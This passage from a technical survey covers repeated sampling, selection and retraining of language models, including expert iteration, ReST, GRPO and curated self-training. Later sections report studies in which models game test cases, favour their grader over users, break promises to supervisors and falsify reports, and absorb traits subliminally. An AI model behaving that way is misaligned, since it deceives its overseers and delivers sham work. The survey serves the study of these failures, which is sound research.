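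The study covers one artificial task and one small model. Testing the same model on another machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the gain from three rounds is uncertain. GRPO's lead of 8 to 11 points on all three sets is more certain, though Chaudhry added the comparisons on the easy and mixed sets after seeing the test results. GRPO's answers hit the length limit more often, and cut-off answers counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off answer from the fine-tuned models had been right, GRPO would have led by at least 6 points. On a separate set of longer problems, too many answers were cut off to allow a conclusion.

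Chaudhry also warns that this version of fine-tuning may have been unusually weak, because it had no cap on answers per prompt and drew its samples only once. Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that a method that filtered its samples and drew new ones at every iteration was competitive with GRPO.

Limiting the number of samples kept per prompt may not be enough to make this kind of fine-tuning improve a model. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) tested one round of it on a ranking task with 6,000 prompts, keeping at most one of eight answers to each. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point on the development set. The 8-billion-parameter model did, but its score on the test set fell from 0.237 to 0.211.

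## Repeating the cycle of sampling, selecting and retraining

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of fine-tuning on best-of-n winners makes a model at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the original model. To improve the model further, a developer can sample from the new model, select the best outputs and retrain again. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this kind of cycle *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*.

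### From board games to language models

Anthony and colleagues taught a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. The network, called the "apprentice", picks moves instantly. The "expert" is a slower search program that simulates thousands of continuations before choosing a move. Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
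2. The expert searches for good moves in each position.
3. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches toward promising moves.

The last step makes the expert stronger, so the apprentice always has something better to imitate. In one test, search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without it. Doubling the number of simulations instead of adding the network won only 56%. The final program started with no knowledge of strategy and beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, uses the same cycle.

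Repeated selection works well for board games because the rules determine the score exactly. A game of Hex always has one winner, and the designer wants a network that wins, so the proxy score equals true quality. The network may misjudge an unfinished position, but training on the results of finished games keeps correcting such errors.

Most language tasks have no such rules. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the cycle to translation, using a learned reward model to score the outputs. In the "Grow" step, the model writes many translations of each sentence, and the developer adds them to the original human ones. In the "Improve" step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. The developer repeats this step with higher thresholds, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, before the model writes new translations.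 On one German–English dataset, the average score rose from 70.9 out of 100 to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a simpler version, ReST-EM, to mathematics and programming problems with a pass/fail check. In each round, the latest version of each PaLM 2 model generated 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and used them to fine-tune the original model rather than the latest one. Three rounds raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 6.3 percentage points.

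### How selection compounds

If the model learns to reproduce the distribution of each round's selected outputs exactly and the scoring function stays the same, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-(n^k). An output's rank is the share of the original imitator's outputs that score lower, so a share t of the original outputs rank below t. The best of n outputs ranks below t only if all n do, so after one round a share t^n of the new model's outputs rank below t. The second round draws n outputs from this model, and the best of them ranks below t with probability (t^n)^n = t^(n²). After k rounds the probability is t^(n^k), the same as for the best of n^k outputs from the original imitator.

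*BOND* uses this result to reach strong selection by repeating the cycle with a small n. The table applies the result to best-of-16. The last column gives the highest possible frequency of an output that the original imitator produces once in a million samples.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single n | KL divergence (nats) | Limit for the rare output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.0016% |
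| 2 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.1 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | 65% |

Four rounds need 64 samples per prompt, whereas a single round with the same effect would need 65,536. Best-of-n is a mild form of optimization mainly because a large n takes too much compute, and repeating the cycle avoids most of that compute.

Repetition also compounds errors in the score. In the earlier example, one sample in 1,000 had a flaw that made it outscore every sample without the flaw. One round of best-of-16 gives an average quality of 1.15, close to the best possible value of 1.27. A second round lowers the average to about 0.4 and a third to −4.9. The first round would give a developer little warning of this decline.

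A fixed pass/fail check, by contrast, has no further effect once the model has learned one round perfectly. All the new model's answers to the same prompt pass, so filtering them removes nothing. If 10% of the original answers passed, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely, however many rounds follow. The same is true of any fixed threshold. Selection compounds only if the developer keeps raising the threshold, as in ReST, or always selects the top tenth of the latest samples.

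### How real training differs

In practice, the model doesn't learn each round perfectly. By the fourth Improve step, Gulcehre and colleagues were training on translations that scored at least 95 out of 100, yet the model's translations of new sentences averaged 77.8. Some sentences may have had no translation above the threshold, and what the model learned from the others carried over only partly to new sentences. There was therefore still plenty to select from in the second Grow step.

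With a pass/fail check, a second round can also help because the model learns imperfectly and what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. Singh and colleagues compared further rounds on MATH with a single round that used three times as many samples. The single round reached 40.3% accuracy, while the ordinary procedure reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. In the ideal case, all three figures would be the same. The differences are only suggestive, because they are small and results in an unrelated comparison in the paper varied noticeably by chance.

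More rounds also increased the risk of overfitting. Accuracy on the training problems rose with each round, but accuracy on new MATH problems rose little after the first round. On APPS, a programming benchmark with about a third as many training problems, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round. Retraining the original model each round led to better performance on a different set of programming problems than continuing to train the previous round's model.

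However, restarting does not restore the original limit on density ratios, because the training examples still come from the latest model. An output that became 16 times as likely in the first round can become 16 times as likely again in the second. Suppose a developer tested the original imitator 100,000 times and never saw a certain failure. After five rounds of best-of-16, those tests would give little assurance that the final model rarely fails that way. The limits also don't cover habits that the model carries over to new prompts.

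### When the cycle becomes reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in the direction that most increases its average reward. For a model π, this direction is

E_π[ R(y) · ∇ln π(y) ]

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and ∇ln π(y) is the direction that most increases the probability of y. If R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, only passing answers contribute, and each contributes exactly what ordinary imitation training on it would. Fine-tuning on filtered samples is therefore reinforcement learning if the model draws new samples before every small update.

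The two methods differ when the model takes many training steps on old samples. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this limits progress until the model draws new samples.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, make a related argument about GRPO, the method that Chaudhry compared with fine-tuning. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a share q of the answers pass, the weights are

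√((1−q)/q) for a passing answer and −√(q/(1−q)) for a failing one

At a pass rate of 10%, GRPO gives each correct sample an advantage of 3 and each incorrect one −1/3. At 90%, the advantages are 1/3 and −3. Rare successes therefore get much more weight than common ones, which partly offsets the dominance of easy prompts in filtered fine-tuning.

Samineni and colleagues assume that the reward comes only at the end of an answer, is either 0 or 1, and counts equally toward every token. They also drop the KL penalty and assume that each update is small enough not to trigger GRPO's limit on changes in probability. Under these assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on the model's own samples, with positive weights for right answers and negative weights for wrong ones. In their experiments on GSM8K and a number puzzle called Countdown, this fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

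The result covers a version that also learns from failures, whereas the usual filter discards them. With fresh samples, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average update, as Le Roux and colleagues note, so including failures mainly makes the updates less noisy. With old samples, learning from failures changes the direction of training, which may partly explain why GRPO outperformed repeated fine-tuning in Chaudhry's comparison.

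The GRPO formula also has a small flaw. It divides an answer's weight by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer with 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 1,000. Samineni and colleagues argue that answers grow longer during training mainly because of this division, combined with equal credit for every token, rather than because of better reasoning.

### Repeated curation and loss of variety

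People can run the same cycle without meaning to. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, and developers may train later models on such data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens if this cycle repeats in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

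In one model of this cycle, a user picks one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much the user likes the output. This is soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1, and each round can make an output at most K times as likely. When K is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r), up to a normalizing constant, and t rounds multiply it by exp(t·r). This matches the KL-regularized policy with β = 1/t, so each round has the effect of weakening the penalty for moving away from the original language model.

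The nonsense answer from the earlier example, which has a score of 10 and starts as one in a billion outputs, makes up 0.0013% of outputs after one round, 6% after two and 99% after three.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the original model could produce outputs with the highest possible reward, the cycle converges to those outputs in their original relative proportions. All other outputs disappear, including those that users liked almost as much.

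They tested this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In each round the generator produced 50,000 pictures, and simulated users chose 2,500 for retraining. When the users preferred pictures that a classifier recognized as airplanes, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, users preferred pictures that the classifier could place in any category with high confidence. This rule was not designed to favor any category, but the number of pictures in each category became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

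Mixing in original data can prevent this collapse. Suppose that selected samples make up a share η of each round's training data and that no output is more than M times as likely as it originally was. After another round of best-of-n, the limit becomes (1 − η) + η · n · M. Over many rounds, this settles at

highest density ratio = (1 − η) / (1 − ηn), if ηn < 1

Ferbach and colleagues prove the equivalent limit on KL divergence. With best-of-16 and training data that is 5% selected samples, no output becomes more than 4.75 times as likely, no matter how many rounds are run. The limit applies to good outputs too, so this protection also restricts how much the model can improve.

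Once selected samples make up 1/n of the data or more, the formula gives no protection. If half the data come from best-of-16, an output that starts with a probability of one in a million and scores higher than all others grows to 49% of the model's outputs in seven rounds. The original data still preserve variety, because they make up the other half. In the CIFAR-10 test, a mixture with one third selected pictures kept the categories roughly equal while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

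Adding real data to the training set protects a model less well if some users choose pictures to damage it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data brought the model's outputs closer to the real distribution but was not enough to defend against such users.

These analyses assume that users' tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. If training uses only selected samples, any output with distinctive features can take over, provided it is common enough at the start and users already lean toward it. An output may therefore win only because it was popular early on. With enough original data, the process instead leads to the same mix of outputs from every starting point. But the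 proof relies on a very cautious estimate. When tastes are fixed and users have moderately strong preferences (τ = 1 in the paper's notation), it guarantees a stable result only if selected samples make up less than about 0.7% of the data.

Variety matters to developers who still plan to use best-of-n after training, because choosing the best of 64 nearly identical samples gains little. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that best-of-n worked less well at large n after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Singh and colleagues found no such loss after a few rounds of ReST-EM. At every number of attempts they tested, their model was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once, though the advantage was usually largest for a single attempt. They kept at most ten solutions per problem and restarted training from the original model each round, which may have helped.

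*The Best of N Worlds* proposes training the model directly to maximize the highest reward among several samples, which encourages it to keep producing varied samples. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes a similar method that selects the answer with one score and trains the model with a separate, more reliable reward. The model can then learn to avoid answers that the first score would rate too highly.

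### Models that judge their own outputs

Some developers also use the model to score its own answers. They may ask it to rate each answer, or keep the answers that match the majority. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that systematic biases may grow when the same model generates and judges the answers.

Suppose a model answers "12" to a question in 60% of samples and "15" in the other 40%. If the developer keeps only the majority answer and the model learns it perfectly, the model will always answer "12". This helps if 12 is right, but if 15 is right, later rounds cannot recover it because the model never produces it again. Majority voting therefore works only on questions where the model's most common answer is already right, or on other questions that benefit from what the model learns from those.

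When a model rates its own answers, retraining can also change its standards. If training on confident answers makes the model rate confidence more highly, each round strengthens the preference that guides selection in the next. The drifting tastes studied by Wei and colleagues have a similar effect. Even an imperfect outside check at least stays the same while the model changes.

### How the cycle exploits errors in the score

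A fixed pass/fail check limits how far an exploit can spread on one prompt, but the exploit can still spread between prompts. Suppose a coding model has a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem, and it uses the trick in 1% of its attempts at any problem. Half the problems are easy, and the model solves them in 50% of attempts. It never solves the others. If the developer draws 100 attempts per problem and keeps every pass, about 4% of the kept programs use the trick. If the developer keeps only one passing program per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data, the share rises to 40%. All the programs kept for hard problems use the trick, and the next model may use it on every problem.

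Methods that help a model pass harder problems can add to this risk. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints because, in preliminary experiments, the hints substantially increased the number of solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Learned scores are easier to exploit because a higher score is usually possible. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning quickly exploited weaknesses in BLEURT and BLEU, two automatic measures of translation quality, and could produce worse translations with higher scores. ReST also raised scores on both measures, and human raters preferred its translations to the original model's, so its gains were at least partly real. But after three Improve steps, best-of-200 reached the main reward model's maximum score, which was higher than the score of the human reference translations. At that point the score could no longer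 distinguish better translations from ones that merely suited the reward model.

Developers can respond by retraining the scorer between rounds on the latest model's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how well this works in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they trained a reward model on new comparisons, then used it to train a language model with 410 million parameters by reinforcement learning. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment.

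After the first round, true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, falling below the range of positive scores where it started. In later rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. The best approach was to train each new scorer on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the language model from its original version. The scorer was therefore trained on the flawed answers that earlier models had used to exploit earlier scorers, and the new model had not yet learned to produce them. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

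When training instead continued from the previous round's model, the harm from overoptimization persisted. With scorers trained on a sample of old and new comparisons, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its outputs had become so similar that even a better scorer had few good answers to reinforce.

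## What a filter on outputs lets through

Most of the failures so far began with a score that rated some outputs too highly. But a filter can score every output correctly and still teach a model something its developer does not want. Training on the outputs that pass reinforces everything they have in common, including features the filter never checks, such as the faulty reasoning behind some correct math answers.

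Call any such feature a trait, and let z be 1 for outputs that have it and 0 for the rest. After selection, the average of z is the imitator's average of w·z divided by Z, where w is the selection weight and Z its average. The trait's frequency therefore changes by

E_π[z] − E_π0[z] = Cov(w, z) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the imitator's samples. Biologists know this as the selection part of the Price equation, which describes how traits spread in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning on language models. In models trained with GRPO, its estimates closely tracked the trait frequencies they measured.

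Suppose a model gets 40% of math problems right and sounds confident in 60% of all its solutions and 75% of its correct ones. A filter that checks answers without error keeps only the correct solutions, so it raises the share that sound confident by 15 percentage points. This rise equals the covariance between passing the filter and sounding confident, 0.30 − 0.40 · 0.60 = 0.06, divided by the pass rate of 0.40. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the model may sound more confident on every problem, including those it gets wrong, and a more accurate answer check would not prevent this.

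### Removing every gamed solution

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested a filter of this kind on programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by gaming the tests, that is, by treating the wrong case as an exception. They ran the experiment in three steps with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

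1. Instruct the model to pass the tests even if this requires special exceptions. With this instruction, 28% of its solutions gamed the tests.
2. Draw ten solutions to each problem, select ones that do not game the tests, and remove any gamed solutions that remain.
3. Fine-tune the model on the surviving solutions, without the instruction in the prompt.

Only 146 examples remained after filtering. A language model judged them, and the researchers then checked many by hand and removed two or three gamed solutions that the model had missed.

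On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before. Keeping the instruction in the training prompt made gaming less common. The researchers had first seen the increase in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because one option was gamed and the other was not.

The filter classified gaming correctly, but it did not check whether programs worked. One of ten randomly chosen programs that passed is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s, but it returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already in order and needs no swaps.

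The reasoning in the outputs that passed the filter probably carried the tendency to game the tests. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the reasoning included a plan to return the first of three numbers to satisfy a wrong test, but the program correctly returned the largest.

An invented example shows how clean solutions could have this effect. Suppose that with an ordinary prompt, the model's reasoning mentions gaming the tests in 10% of answers, and half of those answers then game them, for an overall rate of 5%. With the instruction, the reasoning mentions gaming in 56% of answers, and half of those game the tests, for an overall rate of 28%. Out of every 100 answers, the filter removes these 28 and leaves 72, of which 28, or 39%, mention gaming without doing it. If the model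 learns to mention gaming that often, it will game the tests more than before unless training also cuts the chance that it games them after mentioning it from 50% to below 13%.

This example depends on the change of prompt. If the samples had come from the ordinary prompt, only 5% of the survivors would have mentioned gaming, and the same filter would have made gaming rarer. The usual limit on density ratios also depends on the samples coming from the developer's starting model and prompt. This filter keeps 72% of the samples, so by itself it could raise a 10% trait to at most 14%. The rest of the rise to 39% comes from the instruction.

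With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning would exactly copy the examples that passed the filter, and the retrained model would never game the tests on problems like these. The effect therefore depends on imperfect learning, which is likely with 146 examples. One reader of the post expected much longer training to reduce gaming below its original rate.

The effect of this training also depends on how often a model gamed the tests beforehand. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's clean solutions, gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already gamed the tests often. In every model, however, training without the instruction led to more gaming than training with it.

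Some of the post's comparisons are open to dispute. Training on clean solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much gaming as training on gamed solutions with it. One reader objected that these cases are not comparable, because keeping the instruction partly teaches the model to game tests only when told to. Another suspected that the filter had mainly left problems that are hard to game. Azarbal and colleagues replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find a clean solution even where gaming was common. They agreed that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable test.

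They also say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's most advanced models game tests. It could still matter to developers who generate training examples with a long, carefully written prompt and then leave it out of training, a common way to make a model perform well without the prompt.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

A stricter filter can screen for a trait that shows up in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems to contain no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a design in which a "teacher" model receives a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" and continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model then trains on the numbers, which never mention the trait. The student still sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal and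 even writes cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Gemma-3-4B.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is a small change that produces the trait. On any input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)δ, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction

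J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

The dot product of this direction with δ is |J(x)δ|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, unless the two models already agree on those sequences. The same change in parameters would have a different effect in an unrelated model. The calculation is only a rough guide to these experiments, because the trait came from a prompt and the student saw sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full probabilities.

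Azarbal and colleagues reasoned from the shared-base condition that if the increase in gaming had been purely subliminal, GPT-4o-mini's solutions would not have affected other base models. The solutions did affect them, so readable content, such as the discussion of test cases, must explain at least part of the increase. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

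*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid subliminal learning by training the whole network. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

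A model that trains on its own samples always shares a base with their source. If the samples come from the same model under the same prompt, the source has no extra trait to pass on, and only selection can change how common a trait is. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning, then retrains an earlier version on the trained model's correct samples, as some of the pipelines described above do. The samples might then pass on habits from the reinforcement learning stage, even if every answer is correct.

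### Changing the prompt and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to train with the same prompt that produced the samples, which reduced gaming in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. Azarbal and others have also proposed *recontextualization*, which changes the prompt in the opposite direction. The developer generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains the model to give those answers under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. In the invented example, this would lower the share of reasoning that mentions gaming instead of raising it.

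Another option is to reject solutions whose reasoning mentions the tests. Azarbal predicted that halving such mentions would weaken the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. But this filter also favors reasoning that doesn't state such intentions, and it can't remove a trait that readers can't see in the text.

Mixing in ordinary samples from the original model preserves variety when the cycle repeats and also dilutes unwanted traits. If selected samples make up a share η of the data, then in the ideal case both the change in a trait's frequency and the intended improvement are η times as large as with selected samples alone.

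If a filter misses some gamed solutions, training on them may cause problems beyond gaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which training on obvious gaming also made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. One response is *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that gaming is acceptable, so that gaming the tests no longer conflicts with the instructions. According to the paper, this helps only partly and can still have unwanted effects in other situations.

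*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to achieve the same thing by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as compatible with good behavior. The model then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could game by exiting before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehavior.

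### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues studied a trait that would be especially hard to remove by filtering outputs. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behavior depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can give identical answers.

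To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other was trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition. The early and late versions come from a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model.

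| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The tendency to follow the grader also rose on harmless matters of programming style, on average across 14 sets of tasks. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

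All of this evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the rise with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

Højmark and colleagues also made test models by filtered imitation. They instructed the open model gpt-oss-120b to serve one party, such as the grader, and kept only the runs whose final action matched that party's wishes. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and fine-tuned it on the result. When documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences on one point of programming style, the model trained to serve the grader favored the grader's preference by 81 percentage points, compared with 29 for the unmodified model.

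This model learned the grader's style preference from documents it read only after the filtered fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning must have taught it to follow the grader more generally, not just to repeat particular actions. But the filter was designed to select for that behavior, so the result doesn't show how often a filter meant for something else would have the same effect. A model trained to serve users was also less consistent, and still slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

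Researchers have begun to study which conditions make such traits spread. In December 2026, the AI safety organization Apollo Research and coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes as a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine one possible pressure, the variety of the training tasks. In this model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first, because a general strategy can gain from success on every task, while a trick that works on only one task gains nothing from the others.

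The same reasoning applies to filtered imitation, but the amount of selection is usually much smaller. Suppose 1% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these answers pass a check 60% of the time while others pass 50%. One round of filtering and retraining raises their share to only 1.2%. If the developer repeats the cycle on new problems and the pass rates stay the same, the odds of such an answer grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and the share reaches 49% after 25 rounds. Reinforcement learning often makes hundreds of updates, each on fresh samples, so a small advantage can grow far more than it would in one or two rounds of fine-tuning.
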